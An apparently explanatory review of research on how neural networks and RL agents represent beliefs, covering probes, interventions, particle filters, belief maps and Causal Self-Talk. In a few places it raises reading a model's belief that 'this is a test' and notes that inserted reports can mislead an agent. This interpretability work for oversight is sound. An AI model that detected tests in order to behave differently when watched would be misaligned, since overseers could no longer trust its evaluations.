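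To test this, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token forecast. They measured how far apart each pair of beliefs was in the network's representation. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the forecasts explained only 31%. So the network represented situations differently even when its next-token forecast was the same.

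They found this geometry only when they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. No single layer contained it, and the last layer did particularly badly, presumably because only the next forecast still matters there. A probe on one layer can therefore miss a belief that the network has. (The longer vector also gives a regression more freedom, and 36 points are easier to fit than a fractal, so I-shaped coincidences of geometry are harder to exclude here than in Mess3.)

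The theory doesn't require a transformer to store beliefs linearly. A recurrent network cannot recover a distinction it has discarded, but a transformer can go back to the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without any linear representation of the beliefs. Experiments found that ordinary training does lead to a linear representation.

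### How attention approximates the update

The exact update works through the tokens one after another, whereas attention handles all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took apart one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 to see how they get around this. They found that attention computes something close to

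$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The first term is the belief before any evidence. Each token then adds its own correction, as if it were the only token in the sequence.

In the two-state example, a single A raises the probability of the first state by 23 percentage points, and this correction shrinks by a fifth with each later step. Two As therefore give 50 + 18 + 23 = 91%, while the exact answer is 85%. After a third A the sum is 105%, which is impossible for a probability, and the exact answer is 90%. Adding separate corrections is only a first approximation, and in the trained networks the MLP then reshapes the result so that it is nearly correct. Piotrowski and colleagues observed a different fractal after attention and the correct one after the MLP,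 but they could not fully describe the mathematics of the MLP's step.

Their theory also predicts how much attention each token gets. In Mess3 with a probability $x$ of moving to each other state, a token's influence $n$ steps later should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, and the attention weights followed this curve. If $x$ is greater than one third, $1-3x$ is negative, so a token that favors a state counts against it one step later. Attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with a single attention head performed worse on such processes. Adding a second head, which contributed with the opposite sign, solved the problem. This is better evidence than a good regression fit, because the theory predicts a specific failure and its fix from the process alone. The agreement was closest when each state produced its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, a range that excludes the 85% used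 in the original experiment.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a transformer on sequences that each came from a new, randomly drawn process with five states and five symbols. A header described the process's probabilities, so the network had to learn the updating procedure and could not memorize answers. They compared its predictions with the exact Bayesian predictions at every position. The largest difference between the two probabilities for any event averaged 1.8 percentage points.

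Their main measure was the *entropy* of each prediction, the amount of uncertainty in it. A forecast of 80% A and 20% B has the same entropy as the reverse, so they also compared the full distributions by *KL divergence*, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.00011. Comparing predictions with an exact posterior is about as strict a test of behavior as anyone can apply, though it reveals little about the mechanism inside.

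### Whether the network uses the belief

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether their network performs Bayesian updating with the beliefs they found. A regression cannot establish this, and it may not even show that the network learned anything. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states, and linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) between 0.78 and 0.93. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did a probe given only the last four tokens and no activations. In these processes, much of the belief can be worked out from the most recent tokens, and even a random network passes those on. Shai and colleagues reported that their fit improved over training, which guards against the possibility that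 an untrained network would do as well, but not against the possibility that the last few tokens would.

Interventions distinguish the cases better. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the hidden state, the prediction changed much more if the two sequences had different inferred states than if they had the same one. When the tokens gave almost no evidence, this difference nearly disappeared, although probes still reached an $R^2$ of 0.78.

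Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, went further by replacing the belief itself. They trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simple simulated agents, each responding to the other's last action. The activations contained a separate belief about each agent, recovered with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They then overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the new combination of beliefs, and a partial change in the belief gave an intermediate prediction. This result meets Roy and colleagues' definition of causal faithfulness, with prediction as the behavior. Replacing the belief did not work for every process they tried.

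Separate beliefs also take fewer numbers to represent. A joint belief about ten independent variables with three values each needs 59,048 numbers, far more than any residual stream has, while ten separate beliefs need 20. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers keep independent factors in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation, even when they have enough room for the joint belief. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a single hypothesis, such as "this is a test", because that hypothesis could have its own part of the activation. But Ehrlich and colleagues also found that blurring the observations so that some actions look alike can break the separation.

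### Larger models and natural text

Balcells and colleagues gave six ordinary language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, only long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out the process from the string, and their predictions settled after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. From then on, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the three families of processes that Balcells and colleagues designed, the activations contained more information about the belief than next-token probabilities could explain.

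Replacing the belief at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions toward those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. Some of this effect may come from changing the part of the belief that determines the next-token forecast. Balcells and colleagues changed the rest of the belief and detected the change in later layers, but it is unresolved whether this affects later predictions. The models' predictions were also less impressive than the probe results. The main model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that looks only at the last three to five tokens.

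*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses ordinary-looking documents instead of strings of three letters. Jerpelea had a language model write the documents while steering it at every token along one of eight directions. A hidden process arranged as a ring set the direction, which at each step stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to a neighboring one. Jerpelea could compute the correct belief about the current direction because the writing model's probabilities under each direction were available.

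A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, tracked that belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its most probable state was the true one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact calculation. A second model was trained on similar text in which the hidden state could jump anywhere, so it could not learn the ring. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from recognizing the traces of the current direction. The remaining 0.08 seems to come from having learned which state tends to follow which, since the gap between the models disappeared on text before the first switch, where this does not help.

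In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states in advance and could calculate the target for the regression. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce the same sequences, so even then the choice of states is not unique, and Shai and colleagues use the smallest process. For real text, there is no known list of states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like triangles in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B without such a list. Levinson used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of thousands of learned features, then grouped related features and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with four corners.

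If the position in such a shape is a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in some form, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also had support from steering. Its corners appeared to stand for text in the third, first and second person, based on labels from another language model that read examples. But position in this group predicted better than single features only near the corners, where a belief would be almost certain, and not in the interior, where a belief would be spread over several hypotheses. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would take collections of natural text with known correct labels.

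## Agents built around a readable belief

If the designer computes an agent's belief outside the network and supplies it as input, nobody has to search the network for it. Engineers in robotics and aerospace routinely work this way, first estimating a probability distribution over the unknown state and then choosing a control action. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, apply the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They argue that it lets an engineer improve a sensor or a motion model without changing the *policy*, the part of the agent that chooses actions. They also argue that, after a failure, an investigator can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy acted badly on a correct belief.

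### From weighted guesses to an action

In Ant Tag, one of their eight tasks, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") has to catch a moving target in a square cage nine units wide. It can sense the target only within three units. An exact belief would need a probability for every point in the cage, so the belief comes from a particle filter, the same approximation that Lambrechts and colleagues used for Mountain Hike. This filter has 100 guessed positions, or *particles*, whose weights add up to 1. At every step, the filter does the following:

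1. It moves each guess by the target's own motion rule, random choices included.
2. It corrects the weights. If the ant sees the target, guesses near the sighting gain weight. If the ant sees nothing, the filter cuts the weight of every guess within sensing range to a tenth.
3. If a few guesses have come to carry most of the weight, it replaces some of the light ones with slightly shifted copies of heavy ones.

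Suppose 30 of 100 equally weighted guesses place the target within range and the ant sees nothing. The combined weight of those 30 falls from 0.30 to 0.03, while the other 70 keep theirs at 0.70. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.03/0.73, or about 4%, that the target is in range. Anyone can find the probability that the target is in, for example, the north-east corner by adding up the weights of the guesses there.

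A neural network needs an input of fixed length in which each number has a set position. Particles have no natural order, and shuffling them must not change the agent's behavior, so an *encoder* first converts them into a fixed-length code. The simplest encoder computes their mean and covariance (where they center and how they spread). But if half of the particles place the target at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0, even though no particle places the target near 0.

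Another encoder evaluates the *cumulant-generating function* at several chosen vectors $t$:

$$K(t) = \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{t \cdot x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is a guess and $w_i$ its weight. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the two-lump belief gives almost the same value at $t = 0.1$ (0.005 for both). At $t = 3$ the values are 4.5 for the bell curve and 2.3 for the two lumps, so evaluating the function far from zero reveals the shape. Gupta and colleagues also tried the gradient of $K$, which is the average guess after guesses in the direction of $t$ have received extra weight. It did at least about as well as $K$ itself on all the tasks.

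The remaining encoders are neural networks. *Deep Sets* applies the same small network $\psi$ to every guess, takes a weighted sum, and passes the result through a second network $\rho$:

$$\text{code} = \rho\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \psi(x_i, w_i)\Big)$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so neither does the code. *PointNet* takes the largest value over all guesses instead of the sum, and the *Set Transformer* uses attention to relate the guesses to one another before combining them. Each produces 64 numbers.

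The policy is a small network that receives this code along with the positions and velocities of the ant's own body, and outputs a force for each of eight joints. A standard algorithm trains it to favor actions that led to more reward than expected. The policy never receives the target's coordinates, so its only information about the target comes from the belief. An experimenter could therefore test the belief's causal faithfulness by moving all of the guesses to another corner and watching where the ant goes. Gupta and colleagues did not run this test, which an ordinary probe cannot pass.

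### What the encodings preserve

Two harder versions of Ant Tag test the agent's search. Lantern Ant Tag shortens the sensing range to 1.5 units. Hideout Ant Tag puts the target in one of two dens, and entering either of two decoy dens ends the episode. The two possible layouts have the same mean and covariance. In Car–Flag, the agent has to visit a particular region to learn which end of a track holds the reward. In Odd–Even, it has to name a hidden integer between 1 and 50 from noisy observations that always have the same parity as the integer.

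The other three tasks involve five survivors with radio beacons, and the belief consists of one cluster of guesses for each. In Beacon Sweep, the agent should reach all five survivors. In the other two tasks, it may reach only one and has to pick the survivor who is buried. That survivor's cluster has the fewest guesses in Faint Beacon and the widest spread in Diffuse Beacon.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. For Beacon Sweep, it gives the share of survivors reached. The agent in the first column received recent observations instead of a belief. The last column is for an encoder that Gupta and colleagues trained to predict a label relevant to the task, such as the buried survivor's location, and then froze.

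| Task | Recent observations | Mean and covariance | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | Set Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Ant Tag | 2 | 55 | 85 | 69 | 87 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 0 | 32 | 59 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 73 | 29 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Odd–Even | 26 | 31 | 31 | 57 | 22 | 87 |
| Beacon Sweep | 24 | 22 | 97 | 98 | 21 | 100 |
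| Faint Beacon | 12 | 13 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 14 | 13 | 15 | 30 | 11 | 91 |

The low scores in the first column make an explicit belief look more valuable than it is. In the Ant Tag tasks, the agent in that column saw only the last eight observations. In the beacon tasks, the other agents were given a finished belief at the first step, while this agent had to start without one.

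More surprisingly, in Faint and Diffuse Beacon, agents trained on reward alone did little better than the 20% expected from picking a survivor at random, or even worse, although the belief they were given contained the answer. Gupta and colleagues then trained the Set Transformer to reconstruct the particles from its code. With the encoder frozen after this training, the agent reached 87% of the survivors in Beacon Sweep but succeeded only 13% of the time in each of the other two tasks. A code can thus preserve enough information to reconstruct the belief and still be a poor basis for action. Even when a designer builds a belief into an agent, the agent may not use the information in it.

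Training the encoder on a label can also hurt performance. In Lantern Ant Tag, Deep Sets fell from 59% to 30% after pretraining on the target's position. A single predicted position leaves out the uncertainty, which an agent that rarely sees its target needs in order to choose where else to look.

### Wrong belief or bad action

Gupta and colleagues say that one reason to keep beliefs explicit is to diagnose failures, but they do not test this. Some of their tasks still make diagnosis easy. In Odd–Even, the belief is the exact Bayesian answer, and choosing its most probable integer would be correct on 88% of scored steps. The best agent trained on reward alone was correct on 57%, so the whole shortfall must come from the encoder and the policy. In Ant Tag, the filter can also be wrong, and Gupta and colleagues do not report how many failures come from the filter and how many from the encoder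 and policy.

Hideout Ant Tag shows that the two diagnoses do not cover every failure. The target is in the nearer den with probability 74%, and most of the agents succeeded 70% to 77% of the time. They seem to have searched the nearer den and failed when the target was in the other one. In those episodes, both the belief and the first move were right. Either the agent was unlucky or it never learned to go on to the second den, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

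Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate bad luck from bad choices with a formula. Let $V(s,a)$ be the value to the agent of the situation that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}_b$ be the average over the agent's belief. The expected loss from not taking the best action in each state is then

$$\underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a')]}_{\text{cost of not knowing the state}}$$

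Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left door with probability 0.7 and otherwise behind the right. An agent that opens the left door loses 0.3 on average, all of it because the agent doesn't know where the prize is. If it opens the right door, it loses 0.7 on average, and 0.4 of that is the belief–action gap. A gap of zero means only that the action was the best one given the belief, not that the belief is true.

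They applied the formula to a language model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small grid. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing, even though the belief decoded from its activations became *less* certain. The written reasoning seems to have improved the use of the belief rather than the belief itself. But Okcu and colleagues had to estimate both the belief and the values. On states left out of the fitting, their value model predicted 45% of the actions after reasoning, where guessing among four gives 25%, and the location probe's first choice was right only 13% of the time. A large gap may therefore be an error of measurement, and they say themselves that their measures do not identify the cause of each failure. (In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it had correctly reported that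 the way was blocked, which is harder to explain away.)

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds two gaps in language models that play games with hidden information, one between the true state of the game and the model's belief, and one between that belief and the model's action. A particle filter makes the first gap easier to measure, because an investigator can read the belief directly instead of estimating it.

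### Shorter beliefs and logical ones

A belief can be much smaller than 100 weighted guesses. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes deriving two vectors from the memory of RWKV, a recurrent language model, and giving the policy only those vectors. One represents the agent's best estimate and the other its uncertainty.

Xiao tried a simplified version without a full RWKV network. The agent had to decide whether a hidden label was −1 or +1 from noisy readings. The amount of noise was also hidden and varied between episodes, and the agent lost 0.05 points for each extra reading. Its average return was 0.919, compared with 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary. On noisier readings than any in training, the averages were 0.650 and 0.643, respectively. With three training runs per design, both differences are within the margin of error.

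The general design also doesn't guarantee that the "estimate" and "uncertainty" vectors match their names. If reward alone trains the readouts, nothing forces the second vector to measure uncertainty. Xiao tested a version with an added incentive to match the correct mean and variance, but it earned less on the noisier readings (0.634). Even a correct mean and spread can leave out what the agent needs, as in Hideout Ant Tag.

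Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, represent an agent's beliefs as sentences instead of numbers. The agent has a *belief base*, which is a list of statements it explicitly believes, and background knowledge, which the designer writes by hand as a logical formula. Any statement that follows from the two together is an *implicit* belief, and a program called a model checker decides whether a given statement follows. They call this framework a Belief Base POMDP.

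The case study is a version of the Wumpus World, a classic exercise in artificial intelligence. The agent has to cross a 7 by 7 grid in which two squares each hide a deadly monster called a wumpus. It cannot see the monsters, but it can smell them from any adjacent square. If there is no smell on its starting square (1,1), the belief base contains "no smell at (1,1)". The background knowledge includes the rule that every square next to a wumpus smells, so the model checker infers that there is no wumpus at (2,1).

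The agent learns which moves work well for each belief base, and a *shield* blocks any move onto a square that the agent does not know to be safe. Over ten training runs, the shielded agents never met a wumpus. They took longer routes than the other agents but had the best balance of successes against deaths.

This design gives a complete reason for every forbidden move. If someone deleted "no smell at (1,1)" from the list, the shield would block the move to (2,1), so the agent's caution depends by design on the stated belief. The shield doesn't explain why the agent prefers one safe move to another, because that depends on learned values. It also blocks a move with a 1% risk just as it blocks one with a 60% risk, because neither is known to be safe. In 91 of the 1,081 possible layouts, a wumpus is next to the starting square, and the shielded agent can never leave that square. The guarantee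 also depends on the background knowledge being correct, so it would fail if a wumpus had no smell.

### Recording what the agent expects

All of these beliefs are about the present. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) studied what future an agent expects when it chooses an action. A Q-learning agent stores only the total reward it expects, and they argue that nobody can recover the expected events from that total.

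Take an action that leads to either of two end states, left or right, each of which pays 1. If the agent expects to end up on the left, the Q-value is 1. It is also 1 if the agent expects to end up on the right, or if it considers the two equally likely. The general relation, for rewards that depend only on the state and action, is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a;\,s',a')\, R(s',a')$$

where $R(s',a')$ is the reward for taking action $a'$ in state $s'$, and $H$ is how often the agent expects to do so later, with later visits counting less if the agent discounts the future. The left side is a single number, and many different values of $H$ give the same sum. The example that Yau and colleagues use in their proof has two routes of two steps each. Both routes pay 2, so the value of the starting point does not reveal which one the agent expects to take.

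This is consistent with the proof by Richens and colleagues that an observer can extract a world model from a capable agent's behavior, because their agent accepts new goals. If someone could tell the agent in the first example that only the left state now gives a reward, its new Q-value would be its probability of ending up on the left. An observer cannot run this test on an agent that has learned a single fixed reward.

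Yau and colleagues therefore record $H$, which they call a *belief map*, while the agent learns. The update copies the Q-learning rule, with a marker in place of the reward:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s', a^*) - H(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount, $s'$ the next state and $a^*$ the action with the highest Q-value there. The marker $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is 1 at the current state and action and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each entry in this rule by its reward and summing gives exactly the Q-learning rule. If both tables start at zero, the reward-weighted sum of the map's entries therefore equals the corresponding Q-value after every update.

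In blackjack, a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses immediately by going over 21, which is called going bust. Suppose that winning pays 1 and losing costs 1, and that after a hit the agent's map gives 40% for a win, 5% for a draw, 15% for a loss to the dealer and 40% for going bust. The value of hitting is then 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.15, and the risk of going bust visibly outweighs that of losing to the dealer. (These numbers are invented.)

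Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past hands. In their example, the player has 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The next card cannot take a hand of 7 over 21, so the player could go bust only on a later card. The poorly trained agent's map showed a higher chance of going bust after a hit than the well-trained agent's map did. The poorly trained agent stuck too early, which was sensible given its wrong belief. Simulating its play would show how often it actually goes bust, but not the exaggerated estimate that made it cautious.

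The map does not influence the agent. Q-learning runs the same way with or without it, so overwriting "bust" with "win" in the map would not change the agent's moves. Yau and colleagues guarantee only that the map agrees with the Q-values, and only when both are stored in tables. With neural networks, which start from random values, a second network learns the map separately, so the map may not match the Q-values.

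One conference reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) asked what the method adds to simulating the agent's policy and recording where it goes. The reviewer accepted that the blackjack example shows a difference but wanted evidence that the problem arises in realistic settings. The reviewer also read the proof as a single counterexample, which shows only that recovering expectations is sometimes impossible. One counterexample is enough to rule out a general method for recovering expectations from Q-values alone, but it does not rule out finding them in a network's activations.

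Another reviewer asked how anyone could confirm that the maps show what the agent intends. The reviewer suggested either changing the agent's behavior based on a map or building an agent with a known intention, but Yau and colleagues did neither. A third reviewer wanted evidence that the explanations help their intended users, and pointed to the size of the maps. A task with 1,000 combinations of state and action needs a map with a million entries.

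### The price of a readable belief

Someone has to decide in advance what a readable belief can be about. Each particle in Ant Tag is a possible position of the single target, so the particles can't represent "there are two targets" or "this is a test". Engesser and colleagues list every relevant statement before training. Yau and colleagues suggest shrinking their maps by tracking human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states, but someone would still have to choose the concepts.

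A belief written in ordinary language avoids the fixed list. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) had language models play games such as Wordle, where the player must find a secret word. At each step, the model rewrites a short text stating what it has learned, then chooses its next action using only the rules and that text. Compared with the same models reading the full history, success fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and up to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the game. The texts omitted information or contained errors, including memories of events that never happened. An error in such a text is worse than one in an explanation written afterward, because the agent acts on the text, as Roy and colleagues' agent does on its reports. Rewarding informative texts during training reduced the problem, and in a coding task it cut the gap from 21% to 8%.

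Most of these designs also need a good model of the world. The filter in Ant Tag uses the target's true motion rule, which a real robot would have to learn or approximate. In the beacon tasks, the agents receive ready-made beliefs, and some pretraining labels come from parts of the simulator the agent cannot see. No one has an equivalent model for judging whether a conversation is a test, which would have to predict the messages to expect in tests and in real use.

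Finally, the labels describe the particles, but the policy acts on the encoder's 64 unlabeled numbers. For example, guesses spread out as time passes without a sighting, so a policy could use their spread to track elapsed time. An ant that turned back after a long search would then seem to be responding to uncertainty about the target when it was responding to the time elapsed. Giving the ant widely spread guesses at the start of an episode might expose this mistake, but reading the particles would not.

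## An agent trained to act on its own reports

An agent can also keep an ordinary memory of unlabeled numbers and learn to report part of that memory in a form people can read. Roy and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent with a method they call *Causal Self-Talk* (CST). The agent reports where certain objects are and learns to use these reports as input.

Roy and colleagues wanted a method that developers would actually adopt. In their view, developers mostly avoid explanation methods because nearly all of them fail at least one of five requirements:

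- *Grounded*: the explanation uses terms that mean something to an outsider, such as the names of rooms.
- *Flexible*: the method can produce explanations in different forms, such as labels, graphs or sentences, and works with different kinds of network.
- *Minimally interfering*: it has little effect on how the agent trains and performs.
- *Scalable*: it carries over easily to a network of any size.
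- *Faithful*: the explanation is true of the agent, ideally in a way that someone can check by intervening.

Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, don't change the agent, but they can only point to parts of its input. Reverse-engineering a network by hand can be very faithful, but it takes many hours and often explains only a handful of neurons. Designs like the belief-base agent of Engesser and colleagues are grounded and faithful, but a developer has to build the whole agent around them. A decoder meets the first four requirements but not the last, faithfulness, so Roy and colleagues started with one and looked for a way to make it faithful.

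### Remembering where the ducks are

The test task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated 3D space with five rooms, each with walls of a different color. The agent starts every trial in the middle room, facing a random direction. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork".

The agent receives the view in front of it and a line of text with an instruction, such as to collect a gavagai. When it enters a room and looks straight at the duck, the text also gives that duck's tag. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent earns a reward only if that duck was the right one. The next trial begins with a new random instruction. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, however many trials fit into it.

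At the start of each new trial, there is a 10% chance that the environment shuffles the tags. Otherwise they stay where they are, so an agent that remembers them can usually go straight to the right duck, while one that forgot them between trials would have to search every time, entering two and a half rooms on average to find it.

Suppose the agent has just seen the gavagai in the red room. If a shuffle makes all arrangements equally likely, the agent should give that room a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%, at the start of the next trial. If it then goes there and reads "This is a kleeg", it can be certain that a shuffle has happened. The probability of the red room drops to zero, and each of the other three rooms gets one third, whatever the agent knew about them before.

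### Why an ordinary report has no effect

The agent has a standard recurrent network, and a decoder reads its memory:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t) \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t) \qquad z_t \sim g(m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $\pi_t$ is the policy, which gives the probabilities of the agent's possible actions. The decoder $g$ gives a probability to every possible report, and the report $z_t$ is drawn at random according to these probabilities. As with any ordinary probe, $z_t$ appears in neither of the other two formulas, so overwriting it does not affect the agent.

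The obvious repair is to feed the report back into the agent along with the next observation:

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t)$$

Roy and colleagues call this a *re-routed decoder*. It makes causal faithfulness possible but gives the agent no reason to use the report. The decoder computes the report from $m_t$, which $f$ also receives, so the report adds no information. Because the report is drawn at random, it is even less informative than the memory. If the memory indicates a 70% chance of the red room and a 30% chance of the blue room, the report will still name the blue room 30% of the time.

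### Taking away the memory

Roy and colleagues think of the report as a message, and the trouble with the re-routed decoder is that the sender and the receiver know exactly the same things. Their solution is to make the receiver know less. At some steps during training, they replace the agent's memory with its memory from an earlier step $t'$ of the same episode, but keep the current report and the new observation:

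$$m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_{t'})$$

In all of their experiments $t'$ was 0, so a reset erased everything the agent had learned in the episode. An agent that knew where the gavagai was before the reset now remembers nothing about the ducks, and must search unless it can use the report. The decoder learns to match labels giving the ducks' true locations, which ties the reports to their ordinary meanings. Without these labels, the agent could develop a private code that served it just as well but that nobody else could read.

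The method comes in three versions, which differ in what the agent should achieve after a reset:

- *Reward* (CST-RL). The agent carries on in the environment with its memory erased and learns from the rewards it then earns. There is no additional loss. Each step has a 3% chance of a reset, which makes about 150 resets per episode.
- *Memory reconstruction* (CST-MR). The memory after the reset should match the memory the agent would have had without one. The additional loss is the squared distance between the two:

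$$\mathcal{L}_{MR} = \big\| m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} - m_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

- *Policy distillation* (CST-PD). The agent should *act* as it would have acted without the reset, whatever its memory looks like. The additional loss adds up the KL divergence between the two policies over the following steps, with a weight $\gamma$ for each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PD} = \sum_{\Delta t > 0} \gamma(\Delta t)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{t+\Delta t} \,\big\|\, \pi_{t+\Delta t}^{(t \leftarrow t')}\big)$$

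In the experiments, every step had the same weight, and the sum stopped at the end of a block of steps. Each step had a 3% chance of starting a new block.

Memory reconstruction and policy distillation can use recordings of earlier episodes, so the agent never has to act with an erased memory. A recording of a 5,000-step episode also contains about 12.5 million pairs of a step and an earlier step, and in principle each pair is a training example. Resetting only to the start, as Roy and colleagues did, gives 5,000 examples.

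### Following an altered report

Roy and colleagues tried two kinds of report. A *one-hot* message names a room for each of the four tags, writing each room as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the room. A *language* message is a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room."

To test correlational faithfulness, they measured the probability that the decoder gave to the room the agent visited next after the middle room. The score didn't depend on whether the right duck was in that room. An agent that doesn't know where the duck is has to pick among rooms to which its decoder gives equal probability, so even a perfect decoder would score below 100%.

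To test causal faithfulness, they started each trial by inserting a report that the instructed duck was in a randomly chosen room, then recorded how often the agent went to that room next. There were four outer rooms, so an agent that ignored the report would go to the reported room about a quarter of the time.

With one-hot messages, the re-routed decoder scored only slightly above chance on the causal test, while all three versions of Causal Self-Talk did much better. (Roy and colleagues show the scores only in charts, averaged over five to ten training runs per method.) On the correlational test, the new agents and the ordinary decoders scored about the same, so an investigator who only compared reports with behavior could not have told which agents were able to act on their reports.

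The results were weaker with language than with one-hot messages. The reward version still had a large effect on causal faithfulness, and policy distillation had a moderate one. Memory reconstruction either disrupted task learning or failed to make the reports causally faithful. Roy and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a one-hot message covers all four tags. After a reset, it can restore everything the agent knew about the ducks, whereas a sentence restores only one location, so the agent has to search again when the instruction changes. The agent therefore has less to gain from learning to rely on sentences.

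Memory reconstruction also requires the most information from the message. The agent's memory has 512 units, which may track its position, its heading and much else besides the ducks. A message made up of four choices among four rooms contains at most 8 bits, and a message with one such choice contains at most 2. No message this short can restore the whole memory, and much of what it leaves out may not matter for what the agent does next. Roy and colleagues expect theoretical obstacles to memory reconstruction when the memory is very large or varies in length.

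Their last experiment tested whether a person could guide the agent through its reports, which they call *semantic control*. They shuffled the tags at every trial, so that remembering them was useless, and inserted the true locations into the agent's report at the start of each trial. They compared the agent's reward with what it earned without help, both when the tags changed at every trial and when they never changed. The inserted reports did guide the agent, and the reward version again did best. Anyone who can insert reports could also mislead the agent. The causal test did this on about three trials in four, since a randomly chosen room is usually the wrong one.

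### Reports that work only on an empty memory

When the experimenters inserted a report, they also had to erase the agent's memory. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted report has little effect otherwise, because training only used resets to the start of the episode. But their definition of causal faithfulness doesn't include this erasure. Erasing the memory also makes the test easier to pass, because it leaves the agent with no other information about the ducks.

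The experiments therefore show that the report *can* guide the agent. In normal operation the agent also has its memory, and it may use that to find the gavagai without using the report. The memory transplants of Wijmans and colleagues have a similar limitation.

A stricter test would leave the memory intact, insert a report that contradicts it, and record which one the agent follows. The result would still be hard to interpret, because an agent with a good memory may be right to ignore a report that conflicts with it. The ABBEL experiments of Lidayan and colleagues are less ambiguous, because the written belief is the only thing the language model carries from one step to the next.

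That solution has a drawback, which is the second limit that Roy and colleagues concede. If the agent has only the message, the message must contain everything that matters for its behavior. In DaxDucks four locations are enough, but a robot halfway through cooking a meal would need a very long report. Resetting the memory to a more recent step would help, because the report would only have to cover what had changed since then. The agent would have to learn to combine the report with a partly outdated memory. Roy and colleagues present this as the way forward but did not try it.

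### Learning beliefs from the truth

The agent's beliefs are not recorded, so the decoder was trained on where the ducks actually were. Often this makes no difference. When the environment has just shuffled the tags, the label is the new room, but the agent's memory contains no information about which room that is. Over many such cases, the decoder does best by giving the old room a probability of 92.5%, which is exactly what an agent that has not yet noticed the shuffle should believe.

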